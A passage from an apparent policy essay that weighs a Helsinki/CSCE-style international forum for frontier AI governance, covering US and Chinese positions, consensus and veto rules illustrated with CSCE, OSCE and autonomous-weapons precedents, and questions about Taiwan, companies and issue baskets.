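Governments have less reason to obey rules they had no part in writing. China takes this view of rules written by others. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wrote in May 2026 that China would not accept a passive place in frameworks that the United States had defined alone. She also argued that AI governance must include the Global South and cannot become "a closed club of a few technological powers". Indian or Brazilian officials could raise a similar objection to a deal between the United States and China.

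Supporters of small coalitions reply that outsiders can join later and receive something in return. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is a strong precedent. The United States and the Soviet Union wrote most of the text and presented identical drafts to a wider conference in Geneva, where other states won some changes. The treaty promised help with peaceful nuclear technology to countries that renounced nuclear weapons. Nearly every state eventually joined, but India, Pakistan and Israel never did, and all three built nuclear weapons.

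For AI, the equivalent of reactors and fuel would be chips, computing time and the strongest models. Anthropic's Project Glasswing has shown on a small scale how this might work. It used Mythos to help selected organisations protect their systems, and by July it had expanded to 150 organisations in 15 countries. A coalition could offer the same protection to any government that agreed to report incidents and admit evaluators.

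This offer has two problems. The first is that the supplier can withdraw it. On 12 June 2026 the American government restricted foreign access to Anthropic's newest models without warning users abroad. It later lifted the controls on one of them, but it still limits the more capable Mythos 5 to approved American users. This would have alarmed a finance minister who had accepted inspections in return for access.

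The other problem is that a country that dislikes an American coalition's conditions can turn to China instead. Nearly all of China's models are open source, so anyone can download them without promising anything, and WAICO offers further help on terms that so far include no inspections. Access would be a much stronger inducement if the United States and China set the conditions together, but doing so would first require the kind of bargain that MacCarthy and Schonander think the two countries should not yet attempt.

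Some agreements could spread without chips or models as a reward for joining. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University suggests extending the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons to Britain, France and Russia, then taking it to the UN. Those governments would give up little by promising to keep a human in charge of their nuclear weapons.

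## Whether the United States and China would join

A forum on advanced AI would achieve little if the United States and China stayed away. Its supporters hope that an invitation and a fixed date would help draw them in. Sceptics think rival governments attend such a conference only after they have settled their worst quarrels elsewhere. The history of the CSCE partly supports both views. The conference followed a series of bilateral deals, but the prospect of holding it also influenced the bargaining over them.

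### What the rivals settled before Helsinki

The Soviet Union wanted the West to accept Europe's post-war borders, including the one between the two Germanies, and Western governments wanted easier contact across them. In December 1970 NATO's foreign ministers called the "freer movement of people, ideas and information" essential to co-operation (NATO 1970). They also had a tactical motive. *A State of Peace in Europe*, Hakkarainen's history of West German policy towards the CSCE, describes an internal NATO report from November 1970 whose drafters expected the subject to put Soviet diplomats on the defensive and draw attention to how closed the communist states were.

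The governments most directly concerned dealt with the German question and the nuclear arms race in smaller groups before they negotiated at a conference.

| Date of signing | Parties | What they agreed |
|---|---|---|
| 12 August 1970 | West Germany and the Soviet Union | To renounce force and treat Europe's borders as inviolable |
| 7 December 1970 | West Germany and Poland | The same, including Poland's western border |
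| 3 September 1971 | United States, Soviet Union, Britain and France | Access to West Berlin and its ties with West Germany |
| May 1972 | United States and Soviet Union | The first limits on missile defences and long-range nuclear missiles |
| 21 December 1972 | West and East Germany | To deal with each other as separate states |

The ambassadors first met at Dipoli on 22 November 1972, after four of these five agreements. The two Germanies signed the fifth a month later, more than six months before the foreign ministers opened the conference itself.

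NATO governments had insisted on something like this order. In December 1970 they said they would explore a conference once the Berlin talks had ended satisfactorily, provided other talks were also going well. At the end of May 1972 they agreed to begin preparations. Sir Alec Douglas-Home told the House of Commons in June that they had done so in light of progress on the German treaties and Berlin (Hansard (1972)).

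When 35 governments endorsed Europe's frontiers at Helsinki in 1975, West Germany, which had the most to lose, had already accepted them in its own treaties. This suggests that governments were willing to agree before Helsinki, rather than becoming willing because of it. On this reading, the United States and China should reach a few agreements with each other before anyone invites them to a forum of forty states.

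### The conference as a bargaining chip

But the plan for a conference predated all these agreements. The Warsaw Pact, meeting in Budapest, called for one in March 1969. Two months later Finland's president, Urho Kekkonen, took up the idea and wrote to the European capitals, according to the Russian site Ukraina.ru's *Хельсинская ловушка* ("The Helsinki Trap"). So West German officials knew throughout their talks with Moscow that the Soviet Union also wanted them at a conference. Hakkarainen recounts that Egon Bahr, a close adviser of Willy Brandt, argued that West Germany should attend only if those talks progressed. A West German politician later compared the situation to a wedding that cannot go ahead because half the couple has not turned up.

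The negotiations over Berlin are the best test of how much this leverage was worth. The French foreign minister, Maurice Schumann, thought NATO had set too many conditions in December 1970. Even if the Soviet Union gave way on Berlin, the West could still cite other unfinished talks and refuse to attend, so the Soviet Union might gain nothing by conceding. West Germany adopted the French view in January 1971, and at Lisbon in June, NATO made Berlin the only condition.

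The first results were poor. Western diplomats reported on 9 June that the Soviet negotiators had hardened their position, but the four powers signed the Berlin agreement less than three months later. That autumn the Soviet Union used the same tactic, linking completion of the Berlin agreement to West Germany's ratification of its treaty with Moscow. Both the agreement and the treaty came into force on 3 June 1972.

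These dates fit the idea that the promised conference helped, but they don't prove it. The Soviet Union badly wanted the Moscow treaty ratified. President Nixon had also announced in July 1971 that he would visit China, which gave Soviet leaders another reason to improve relations with the West. The political scientist Richard Löwenthal told Brandt's office in May 1971 that the conference was a particularly poor bargaining chip for a settlement between the two Germanies. The West German foreign minister, Walter Scheel, more or less agreed. He told the Soviet ambassador that once there was a Berlin agreement, nobody could slow the conference down.

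Promising a conference can probably speed up a deal that both sides already have some reason to want. The promise could do this in the 1970s because the Soviet Union had been asking for a conference since 1954 and could not hold a credible one without the West.

### What would play the part of Berlin?

The closest AI equivalent of the nuclear arms limits would be an agreement on the most dangerous uses of AI. The United States and China have made a start with their 2024 statement on nuclear weapons and the unwritten understanding at Shenzhen, but neither limits what companies can build. The equivalent of the treaties renouncing force might be a promise not to sabotage each other's data centres. The nearest parallel to the treaty between the two Germanies is the status of Taiwan, but the comparison fails because East and West Germany had agreed to deal with each other and so could both take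 seats, whereas China will not accept Taiwan as a state.

Advanced chips are the best candidate for the role Berlin played in the Helsinki process, because they are a long-standing grievance in which one side controls the other's access to something it needs. Michigan Public's *China's Xi calls for step up of global effort in AI* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Xi Jinping renewed China's objections to "overstretching" national security, and it also reports the American-led restrictions on technology for China. According to Rediff, Bessent said after the Shenzhen meeting that the United States would restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China.

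The United States and China began an AI dialogue and agreed on an incident channel in 2026 without resolving their dispute over chips. They can therefore hold some talks without an agreement on chips, but limits on AI development may require one, since China is unlikely to accept a ceiling while it believes that the United States is using chips to hold it back. A forum that began with incident reports could probably set the chip dispute aside for several years.

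Specialists in Western AI policy also tend to put bilateral work first. Tanner and colleagues summarise a private discussion held in July. Participants doubted that the UN General Assembly would achieve much in September unless the United States and China first co-operated on specific problems, such as how to respond to incidents involving open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Participants also agreed that American engagement would improve the odds of progress in any multilateral forum.

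The promise of a forum would give the United States much less leverage over China than it gave West Germany over the Soviet Union. China is asking for a global framework and the United States is refusing, so in principle American officials could set conditions for attending, as NATO did. But the Soviet Union had no substitute for a conference with the West, whereas China can seek influence over AI through the UN and WAICO. The United States can also pursue most of what it wants from China in private talks.

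### The American position

The Trump administration's opposition to global AI governance sounds absolute. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, said, "We totally reject global governance of AI" (*Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, White House, 2026). He argued that AI governance must be local because it has to suit the needs of particular people.

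Kratsios repeated the point at the UN Security Council on 23 September, a day after Trump had made the same point to the General Assembly. He said that "sovereign nations", companies and free people, not a global regulator, would secure a prosperous future (MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump's 'Superintelligence' Push to UN Security Council*). He supported international dialogue but said that it must not "drift towards global governance" (Yeni Şafak's *US 'totally rejects' globalist controls on superintelligence at UN*).

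American officials do accept some kinds of co-operation. Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on 'real-world harms'* (2026) reports that Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, said in June that the United States was still talking with allies about how to respond to certain national security threats. The same month the United States and 34 other countries signed a pro-growth joint statement on AI. In September the G20's innovation ministers, including China's, issued a consensus statement on emerging technologies under the American presidency. The Washington Examiner's *China built an AI empire for the global south* (2026), which welcomes Trump's policy, says the statement endorsed pro-innovation policy and workforce development.

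These texts suggest that the administration objects more to control of AI than to large meetings or consensus. A Helsinki-style forum would have no regulator, and the United States could block any text it disliked, so an American president could attend one without contradicting much of what Kratsios has said.

The concern about "drift" is harder to answer. Supporters of an AI forum count the CSCE's progress from voluntary notice to inspections as a success, but an official who wants to prevent drift would see it as a warning. Supporters could offer a text in which each government keeps the right to decide how its own companies test models. But promising that the forum would never ask for more would remove much of the reason for having it.

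The administration's public statements also differ. Bessent said in November that the need to engage in new areas of risk management would grow as the technology advanced (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). He wanted the dialogue with China to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", which is close to the reasoning behind the CSCE's military measures. Nine days later, at the APEC summit in Shenzhen, Trump said that superintelligence had "some bad elements" that needed careful management, but that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" and would not allow it (The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026)). Both men seem to accept a private arrangement with China, but neither has said anything that suggests support for a forum of forty states.

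### The Chinese position

China's official statements are much more welcoming. In *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, a speech given in Shanghai on 17 July, Xi (2026) called for a "consensus-based global governance framework at an early date" and recognised the UN's important role. He also wanted early warning and emergency response systems for AI, and measures that governments would constantly refine to "forestall loss of control".

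He was repeating an established position. China's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 supported discussions within the UN on an international institution to govern AI, and its action plan of July 2025 called for a widely recognised framework for safety. Both passages appear in MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection of quotations chosen to show that China would co-operate. The collection is evidence of what officials have said, but it gives a one-sided picture of China's priorities.

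Xi's speech as a whole gives a better sense of those priorities. He began with openness and innovation, and every specific promise he made was about spreading AI. China would offer developing countries 5,000 places in training programmes and seminars over five years, set up AI application centres with six regional groups such as the African Union, and help 30 countries use an AI system for weather warnings. He did not offer to limit Chinese models, report incidents or admit inspectors. His warnings about loss of control may still be sincere, but they required no concessions from China.

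Premier Li Qiang spoke in 2025 of a framework with "broad consensus", which may mean only that many countries agree with it, so "consensus-based" should not be read as support for the CSCE's decision rule. China also prefers a wider body than the CSCE. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, 2025), written for the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, proposes a system centred on the UN. The report does not bind the Chinese government, but it fits what Chinese officials say. A forum of forty chosen states might look to them like another club unless the UN hosted it or the General Assembly endorsed it.

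There is thus a good chance that China would attend a forum with a UN connection and a large place for development, but it is less clear that it would accept duties there that it has not accepted elsewhere. At Shenzhen, Xi appealed directly to Trump for closer co-ordination on AI risks, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*, so for now he too is using bilateral talks for the most sensitive subjects.

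### Russia, India and the European Union

Russia's membership of WAICO suggests that it is comfortable with an intergovernmental AI body when China leads it. Getting Russian and European representatives to meet would be harder. Evgeny Buzhinsky, a retired general and former treaty negotiator who no longer speaks for the government, told Averre that no Russian representative would ever sit with Ursula von der Leyen or Kaja Kallas, the EU's foreign policy chief. Von der Leyen signed the Finnish and Norwegian leaders' call in September, so the European most likely to promote a wider forum may be someone Russian diplomats would refuse to meet.

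India works with both the United States and China, so it has good reason to attend a forum that includes both and could be a useful broker there. In February it signed an AI partnership with the United States and the declaration of Pax Silica, an American-led group for securing supplies of chips and minerals. The two governments pledged an approach "unapologetically friendly to entrepreneurship", according to Boston Global Forum's *Michael Kratsios at India AI Impact Summit 2026*. India also hosted this year's summit of the BRICS group of emerging economies, where Xi proposed a shared community for open-source AI.

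The European Union favours common rules the most of the three. At the UN dialogue in Geneva, its representative, Roberto Viola, asked for a credible, independent scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom. The EU also joined Pax Silica in June, so it is not working only through the UN. It would fit awkwardly into a Helsinki-style forum, because only states had seats in the CSCE. The six members of the European Community dealt with this in November 1970 by making the conference one of the first subjects on which they co-ordinated their foreign policies, and today's 27 could do the same.

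### The trouble with the name

Calling the proposal "Helsinki" would create its own difficulties, because governments in Warsaw or Tallinn could easily hear "a new Helsinki" as a Russian demand. When Medinsky, Russia's chief negotiator on Ukraine, invoked the "spirit of Helsinki" in November, he was asking for a "new, modern Yalta and Potsdam". Russia is occupying part of Ukraine, which has belonged to the CSCE and its successor since 1992. The reference to Yalta and Potsdam makes matters worse, because there, in 1945, three great powers settled the affairs of countries that were not in the room, which is nearly the opposite of equal seats for 35 states. Averre points out that Medinsky's delegation spoke to no European representatives that week.

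Some Russians dislike the name for a different reason. The Ukraina.ru article argues that the West, unable to defeat the socialist bloc by force, decided to smother it in an embrace. Soviet leaders celebrated the Final Act as a triumph and gave their delegation medals. But the article claims that Western governments then used the vague wording of the humanitarian basket to help break up the Soviet Union. It quotes Adamishin, a Soviet diplomat, as saying he never understood how the text, with its humanitarian "heresies", got through the Politburo.

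Historians would dispute that account of the Soviet collapse, and one article cannot show how common the view is among Russian officials. But the account is easy to believe in Beijing, which matters more here. The Chinese Communist Party has studied the fall of the Soviet Union closely for lessons about its own survival. If Western diplomats present an AI forum as a second Helsinki, Chinese officials may reasonably wonder whether the offer of safety cooperation is meant to draw China into commitments on human rights.

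Finland is no longer neutral, since it joined NATO in 2023. The simplest remedy is to name the forum after its host city. A new name would reassure European governments that are wary of Medinsky's version, but it would do little to win over anyone who objects to the humanitarian basket itself.

### Signs of readiness

Neither government has publicly answered an invitation to a forum like this one, so outsiders can only judge by what each does elsewhere. The first thing to watch is the US–China incident channel. VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) reports that when Bessent described the plans in November, he did not say whether the channel was working. If the two governments named the offices responsible and published a definition of a serious incident, other countries could ask to use the same definition. A prompt answer to a real alert would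 be even better evidence, though the public might not hear of it.

Two upcoming meetings could show whether the United States and China would join. Xi plans to attend the G20 summit in Florida in December 2026, where both countries could accept a sentence on reporting incidents to other governments. That would go beyond the September statement of the G20's innovation ministers. The UN dialogue moves to New York in May 2027. The United States sent a White House adviser to speak at the Geneva session, so sending a minister with authority to agree on common priorities would be a clear change. The American midterm elections are a less useful guide. Yun Sun of the Stimson Center told VOA that Congress could complicate China policy, but that Trump's own preferences would remain influential.

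The best sign of whether China would join would be an offer that put it at some disadvantage. It could report an accident involving a Chinese model, let foreign specialists test one before release, or agree to wider talks while American chip controls remained in force. It could also send officials to the expert discussions due to follow the Finnish and Norwegian leaders' call.

The clearest sign that the United States might join would be a conditional refusal. In December 1970, NATO told the Soviet Union "not yet" and said what had to happen first. Trump and Kratsios have rejected global governance outright. If American officials said they would consider a wider forum once the incident channel had worked for a year, or once China had acted against the theft of American models, other governments could negotiate over those conditions.

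## Whether equal seats and consensus help or block agreement

Before joining a forum, a government will want to know whether the other members could impose decisions on it. Under the CSCE's rules they could not, because any participant could block a decision by formally objecting.

Consensus appeals to a government that expects to lose votes, because any participant can block a text. In October 2026, 163 states voted in the UN General Assembly for negotiations on autonomous weapons, and five voted against, including the United States and Russia, according to The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*. American officials can join a consensus forum without fearing a result like that. Consensus also gives a text more weight. If the United States and China both let a promise on incident reports pass when either could have stopped it, neither can easily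 claim later that others imposed it.

The drawback of consensus is that one government can block any decision, whether it has a serious objection, wants a favour on an unrelated subject, or prefers that the forum fail.

### A worked example

If each state independently accepts a given text with probability 0.98, the chance that all *n* states accept it is 0.98ⁿ. The right-hand column gives the chance that the text is adopted if it takes two objectors to block it.

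| States | All accept | At most one objects |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 96% | almost 100% |
| 35 (the CSCE in 1975) | 49% | 85% |
| 57 (the OSCE) | 32% | 68% |
| 193 (the UN) | 2% | 10% |

A text that nearly every state likes would therefore fail about half the time in a body the size of the CSCE. But states don't decide independently, and most of the ways they influence each other raise the chance of agreement. Allies tend to settle on a position beforehand. If NATO's sixteen members and the Warsaw Pact's seven had each acted as a bloc in the early 1980s, the 35 CSCE states would have made only 14 separate decisions, and the chance of agreement would have been about 75 per cent. That estimate is a little high, since Romania often disagreed with the rest of the Warsaw Pact. Governments also trade, so a state that dislikes one paragraph may accept it in return for another. And once 34 states have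 agreed, they all know which state is still objecting and can put pressure on it.

Requiring consensus can also make agreement harder, because if holding out earns concessions, a government that could accept a text has a reason to pretend that it can't.

The example also gives every state the same probability of accepting, which overstates the advantage of small groups. The chance that all accept cannot exceed the chance that the most reluctant state accepts. If there is a 30 per cent chance that the United States would accept a certain limit on training, neither a two-power deal nor a forty-state forum has a better chance of adopting it. Adding Norway and Singapore then lowers that chance very little. The number of seats matters most for texts that the great powers already find tolerable.

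Negotiators can also rewrite a text until nobody objects, so the percentages are best read as the chance that a text passes unchanged. Negotiators usually agree on some text eventually, though it may have little substance.

### Malta, Yugoslavia and the OSCE budget

Malta was the most persistent objector among the CSCE's small states. In March 1978 its delegate at Belgrade threatened to veto the plan to meet again in Madrid unless the conference set up a committee on Mediterranean issues. The meeting was already two weeks behind schedule, and his was the last objection, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Maltese threat delays end of East-West talks*. Malta hosted a CSCE experts' meeting on the Mediterranean the following year, so the threat probably won it a concession.

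Malta tried again at Madrid, where it wanted a conference on Mediterranean security. Hansard's *Madrid Conference on Helsinki Agreement* records a British minister telling the House of Lords in July 1983 that 34 of the 35 states had agreed on a final document but the meeting still could not close. Malta eventually gave way without getting its conference. The meeting ended on 9 September, according to the CSCE's *Concluding Document of the Madrid Meeting* (1983).

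Malta, a country of about 330,000 people, had thus delayed the others for several weeks with its veto. But the U.S. Helsinki Commission's *Madrid CSCE Review Meeting* (1983) attributes more than two years of negotiation to deep differences between East and West, especially on human rights and military security. The superpowers' disagreements took up far more of the diplomats' time than the veto did, and a smaller conference would have had them too.

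The CSCE made some exceptions to consensus. In January 1992, its foreign ministers agreed in Prague that the other participants could act without the consent of a state responsible for "clear, gross and uncorrected" violations of its commitments on human rights and democracy. They could take only political steps, and only outside that state's territory. Diplomats call this "consensus minus one". In July 1992 the other participants used it to suspend Yugoslavia, by then reduced to Serbia and Montenegro, over the war in Bosnia. A less well-known rule, adopted in Stockholm that December, lets the other participants direct two states in a dispute to seek conciliation, even if neither consents.

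Suspending Yugoslavia from the CSCE did not stop the war, which went on until 1995. The CSCE had sent monitors to Kosovo, Sandžak and Vojvodina, but in 1993 the government in Belgrade refused to let them stay while it had no seat, so the CSCE lost its observers in places where it badly needed them. Consensus minus one also fails when the targeted state has even one ally willing to block a decision. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Belarus alone could have blocked its use against Russia.

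The OSCE's budget dispute lasted much longer than Malta's protest. The journalist Stephanie Liechtenstein explains in *OSCE adopts annual budget for 2026 after five-year gridlock* (2026) that from 2021 the organisation ran on monthly allotments based on that year's budget. Russia blocked new budgets mainly because it disliked the work of the OSCE's office for democracy and human rights. Armenia and Azerbaijan used their vetoes because of Nagorno-Karabakh, the territory they had fought over. In December 2025 the United States demanded cuts of more than ten per cent and signalled that it might leave.

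The states finally agreed in March 2026 on a budget 10.9 per cent below the 2021 level. Strohal and Kemp (2026), in *Postscript*, take this as evidence that consensus is possible even in difficult times, and the states' agreement on another budget in November supports their view. But the outcome also favoured the states with the most leverage. The United States wanted a cut of more than ten per cent and got it. Russia joined the November consensus after the drafters had taken its comments into account, and spending on the humanitarian institutions it complains about will not rise, according to *OSCE Permanent Council adopts 2027 budget* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency TASS.

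Consensus gives the most power to the governments that would mind least if the organisation failed. In an AI forum, the United States would probably be one of them. Majority voting would not fully solve this, because a large contributor could still threaten to leave and withdraw its funding. Keeping the forum's staff and budget small would help more. The CSCE of the 1970s had no permanent staff and therefore no annual budget to block.

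### The talks on autonomous weapons

The closest test of consensus on AI is in Geneva, where states have discussed lethal autonomous weapons since 2014. These weapons can select and attack targets without further human intervention. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Any one party can block an agreement (CNA, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026).

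The early meetings were informal, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, and in 2016 the parties set up a formal group of governmental experts. The convention's papers, CCW GGE (2022) and CCW (2025), record the tasks the parties gave the group in 2021 and 2023.

| Year of decision | Task |
|---|---|
| 2013 | Discuss questions about the technology |
| 2021 | Consider proposals and elaborate possible measures |
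| 2023 | Consider and formulate a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature |
| 2026 | Elaborate an instrument within two years and recommend what legal status it should have |

The GGE on LAWS produced eleven guiding principles in 2019 and later a draft, *Rolling text* (2025), which includes a provisional description of the weapons. The group drafts under a rule that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus". That rule lets delegates explore a compromise without committing to it, but it also means that years of drafting can produce no agreed sentence. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, Austria warned during the drafting that adopting a low-quality definition for the sake of consensus could damage the subject for decades, while the United States thought the group could have both quality and consensus.

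Stop Killer Robots (2026), a campaign for a treaty, counted over 70 states that had said by August 2026 that they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft. The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September, according to a United Nations (2026) transcript. A review conference that opened on 16 November was to decide what to do next.

Russia blocked the agenda on the first day because it objected to letting observers, including the European Union, take part in the debate. Once the talks resumed, most states wanted a mandate to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how they gave up that goal. Løvold works for Lex International, which wants a treaty, so he is not a neutral source. By Thursday evening, delegates had put square brackets, which mark disagreement, around all the operative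 parts of the text. On Friday someone proposed a "framework protocol", but nobody seemed to know what that meant. At about two on Saturday morning, the draft still directed states to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the reference to prohibitions was gone.

The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a significant achievement and said a binding treaty was still possible, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Tired negotiators told NPR that the result was better than nothing (*Killer robots*, 2026). Brazil had wanted proper negotiations, and its ambassador said, "Diplomats are very slow", as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

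The mandates have become more definite over time, from "possible measures" to "elements of an instrument" to "an instrument", which is some progress. But after twelve years no state has accepted a new legal duty, and activists believe that armies have already used such weapons.

It is less clear that a different rule would have restrained Russia or the United States. Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian article based on The Guardian's reporting, says that the convention has produced no new law regulating weapons in thirty years, and that states went outside it to ban cluster munitions in 2008. The parties did adopt a protocol in 2003, but it deals with clearing up unexploded munitions. The United States, Russia and China have never joined the cluster munitions treaty. All three accepted the 1995 protocol banning blinding lasers, which the convention's parties adopted by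 consensus before any army depended on them. Consensus seems to work best early, while states still have little to lose by giving something up.

When one state openly vetoes a proposal, quieter opponents can avoid blocking it themselves. Antena 3 names Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey among the states that preferred a non-binding text, although it also describes European and NATO states in general as open to a new protocol. While Russia was objecting, none of the six named states had to be the one to block agreement.

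The talks are an imperfect guide to a forum on frontier AI. They have a single subject, so delegates have little to trade, and Russia is using drones in a war. The forum would have about forty members and could start with modest promises. But the procedures are similar, which is discouraging. Nakamitsu also regretted that procedural disputes had kept the conference from reviewing how states were applying the existing convention, and a Helsinki-style forum would exist largely to hold such reviews.

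### Ways around a veto

The least drastic remedy is to require consensus for commitments but not for procedure. If 35 states must agree separately on a meeting's agenda, chair, speakers and final text, and each state has a 98 per cent chance of accepting each decision, the chance that all four pass is only 6 per cent. The true figure would be higher, for the reasons given above, but each extra decision gives a determined state another opportunity to stop the meeting.

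Some procedural questions need no decision. The forum could draw the chair by lot, as the CSCE did for its first committee chairs in Geneva, and keep last year's budget until members agreed on a new one. Other questions could go to a two-thirds vote.

*The Helsinki + 50 commemoration* (Perrin de Brichambaut and Simonet, 2025) reports that at confidential talks in August 2025, most OSCE states agreed that limiting the consensus rule on administrative matters would help, but Russia objected. The OSCE can change the rule only by consensus, so one state can block the change. The founders of a new forum could write a different rule at the start. Perrin de Brichambaut, a former OSCE secretary general, and Simonet doubt that rotating the OSCE's chair alphabetically would work. Rotation would carry more risk than it did in Geneva, where a committee chair served for a day, because an OSCE chair serves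 for a year.

The OSCE is deadlocked over who will chair it in 2027. The deadlock could paralyse the organisation, and it shows how much can depend on such a rule. According to EFE, Switzerland proposed a package in which Azerbaijan would take the chair in 2027 and Norway, Austria and Armenia in later years, but could not get enough support.

Voting on procedure would not formally exclude any state, but a state that kept losing votes on who may speak might conclude that the others controlled the forum. A procedural question can also be a substantive dispute, as a vote on whether to let Taiwan speak would be for China.

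Another way to avoid the veto is to make commitments opt-in, so that states that want a measure adopt it among themselves and the others stay in the forum without it. Finland created a voluntary fund in 2025 to protect the OSCE's work from vetoes. Thailand, a partner state outside the organisation, made a notable contribution, but Perrin de Brichambaut and Simonet think the list of donors strengthens the impression that the EU runs the OSCE.

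If 25 governments in an AI forum promised to report incidents within three days, but the United States and China did not, the result would look much like the Paris Declaration. The promise could instead take effect only after both powers and ten other states had accepted it. That would protect members from taking on a one-sided obligation, but it would again let either power veto that promise.

Consensus minus one is the strongest of these remedies. In the worked example, it raises the chance of agreement among 35 states from 49 to 85 per cent. Diplomats told The Guardian that Russia had obstructed the talks in Geneva while the Americans looked for a compromise. Consensus minus one might still have failed there, because Belarus had voted with Russia in October and could easily have objected too.

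A rule that lets the other states override a single objector excludes only that objector. For a limit on training, the objector would probably be the United States or China, and a limit adopted without either of them would leave out much of the world's frontier AI. The rule would be more useful for small matters. If two states were needed to block an agenda, a single government could no longer stop a conference on its first morning, and no state would have to accept a commitment against its will.

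### Equal seats for unequal states

With forty equal seats, a government without a frontier developer would have the same standing as the United States and could call for strict training limits that would not burden its own companies. Under majority voting, this would give the United States and China a strong reason to stay away. Consensus removes most of that concern because either country could veto such limits, so both can accept equal seats.

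The smaller states also get a veto, and some of them would use it as Malta did. The International Monetary Fund avoids this by weighting votes mainly by the size of each member's economy. An AI forum could weight votes by computing power instead. The United States and China would then have about 90 per cent of the votes, based on 2025 estimates by Pilz, Sanders and colleagues. The other 38 governments would have little reason to take part.

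States without frontier AI could also be given observer status. The OSCE has twelve partner states in Asia and the Mediterranean, including Japan, South Korea and Egypt, which an OSCE page (2026) lists separately from its 57 participants. Partners can attend many meetings but cannot block decisions. In an AI forum, this arrangement would leave fewer states with a veto but cause more resentment. Antena 3 reported that Egypt's delegation shouted at the president on the last day of the autonomous weapons conference, after several non-member states were excluded from the negotiations.

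Giving smaller states full seats seems better, provided they cannot block procedural decisions. Some of them host data centres, all could be harmed by a runaway system, and a promise to report incidents is more useful when more governments are entitled to the reports. As in the CSCE, they could have an equal say while paying a much smaller share of the costs.

### Taiwan

Taiwan is a harder problem because it makes most of the world's advanced chips and China would not accept it as a state. Other organisations have included it in three ways, but none would be easy to apply to this forum.

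Taiwan joined the World Trade Organization in 2002, just after China, as a "separate customs territory". That label works because trade rules apply to customs territories. A political agreement among governments has no such neutral category.

An observer seat for Taiwan would require a smaller concession from China, but Taiwan could lose it. Taiwan attended the World Health Organization's annual assembly as an observer from 2009 to 2016. The invitations stopped after Taiwan elected a president whom Beijing distrusted.

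The nuclear precedent is probably the most useful. Taiwan lost its place in the International Atomic Energy Agency after the UN recognised the government in Beijing in 1971, yet the agency's inspectors still work there under an arrangement that includes the United States. Taiwan could likewise declare that it would follow the forum's rules on chips and report its sales through an agreement with another member. It would then be bound by rules it had no say in writing, which is unfair, and its government might refuse. The forum could handle incident reports without Taiwan, but a register of advanced chips would have a large gap.

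### Companies

The companies that build frontier models are not states, so they could not be equal members of a Helsinki-style forum. But they have information that governments need, and only they can carry out many of the promises made there.

Observer seats would let them speak for themselves, but a single state may be able to silence them. Before the 2026 weapons conference, diplomats expected Russia to challenge the long-standing practice of letting observers speak, as Løvold (2026) reported in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty*. In 2024, the convention's annual meeting had already taken place informally because Russia would confirm the rules of procedure only if they restricted observers, according to Varella (2024) in *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*. An AI forum would have to set observers' speaking rights in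 its founding rules and protect them from a later veto.

Governments could instead bring company engineers in their own delegations. Chemical manufacturers advised governments in a similar way during the talks on the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention, and let officials run trial inspections at their plants. Other states cannot easily object to a government's choice of delegates, and the government remains responsible for what its delegation promises.

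But a company that disagreed with its government would have no voice, and the arrangement would favour countries with large developers, since their delegations would understand the technology best. More than one country could also plausibly claim some companies. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London and an American parent company, so Britain and the United States would have to decide which of them answered for it.

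In a parallel track, companies would meet separately and adopt their own commitments, much as developers signed alongside governments in Paris. They could work faster than the diplomats, and a government's objection would not stop them. But each side could leave the difficult part to the other. If developers promise to report incidents to "the relevant authorities" and governments promise to encourage reporting, a foreign country may still never hear about an attack on its hospitals.

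Delegations that include engineers seem best for writing commitments between governments, because someone has to be accountable for each promise. A company track could handle test methods and shutdown procedures, where waiting several months for diplomatic approval would do more harm. Each government would then have to state which company promises it would enforce.

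## Whether safety, benefits and rights belong in one package

A consensus forum makes progress largely by letting governments trade concessions, and the CSCE's single Final Act encouraged trades across its baskets of issues. In an AI forum, some governments would mainly want protection from accidents, others access to the technology, and others limits on how states use it against their own citizens. A single package might give each of them something it could not get alone. But a dispute over censorship could then block an agreement to warn each other about runaway systems.

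### What each basket would hold

The forum reconstructed earlier began with modest promises. If it lasted, its baskets would probably grow to include most of the following.

| Basket | Possible commitments | Who might resist |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Test frontier models before release, warn other states of serious incidents, keep AI from launching nuclear weapons or helping anyone make biological ones | States that expect to win the AI race |
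| Benefits | Provide poorer states with computing time, cheap access to strong models, and training for engineers and officials | States that would pay, or that fear a rival will get the technology |
| Rights | Limit surveillance that uses AI, stop using AI to censor political speech, protect personal data | States that rely on surveillance or censorship, or reject outside scrutiny of their laws |

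Safety, benefits and rights overlap. A strong model could help a hospital in a poor country find weaknesses in its software, but a criminal with access to the same model could use it to attack the hospital. Safety rules can threaten rights. To stop people from using a model to design a virus, a developer may have to record who asks it about dangerous biology, and a government that obtained those records could search them for dissidents.

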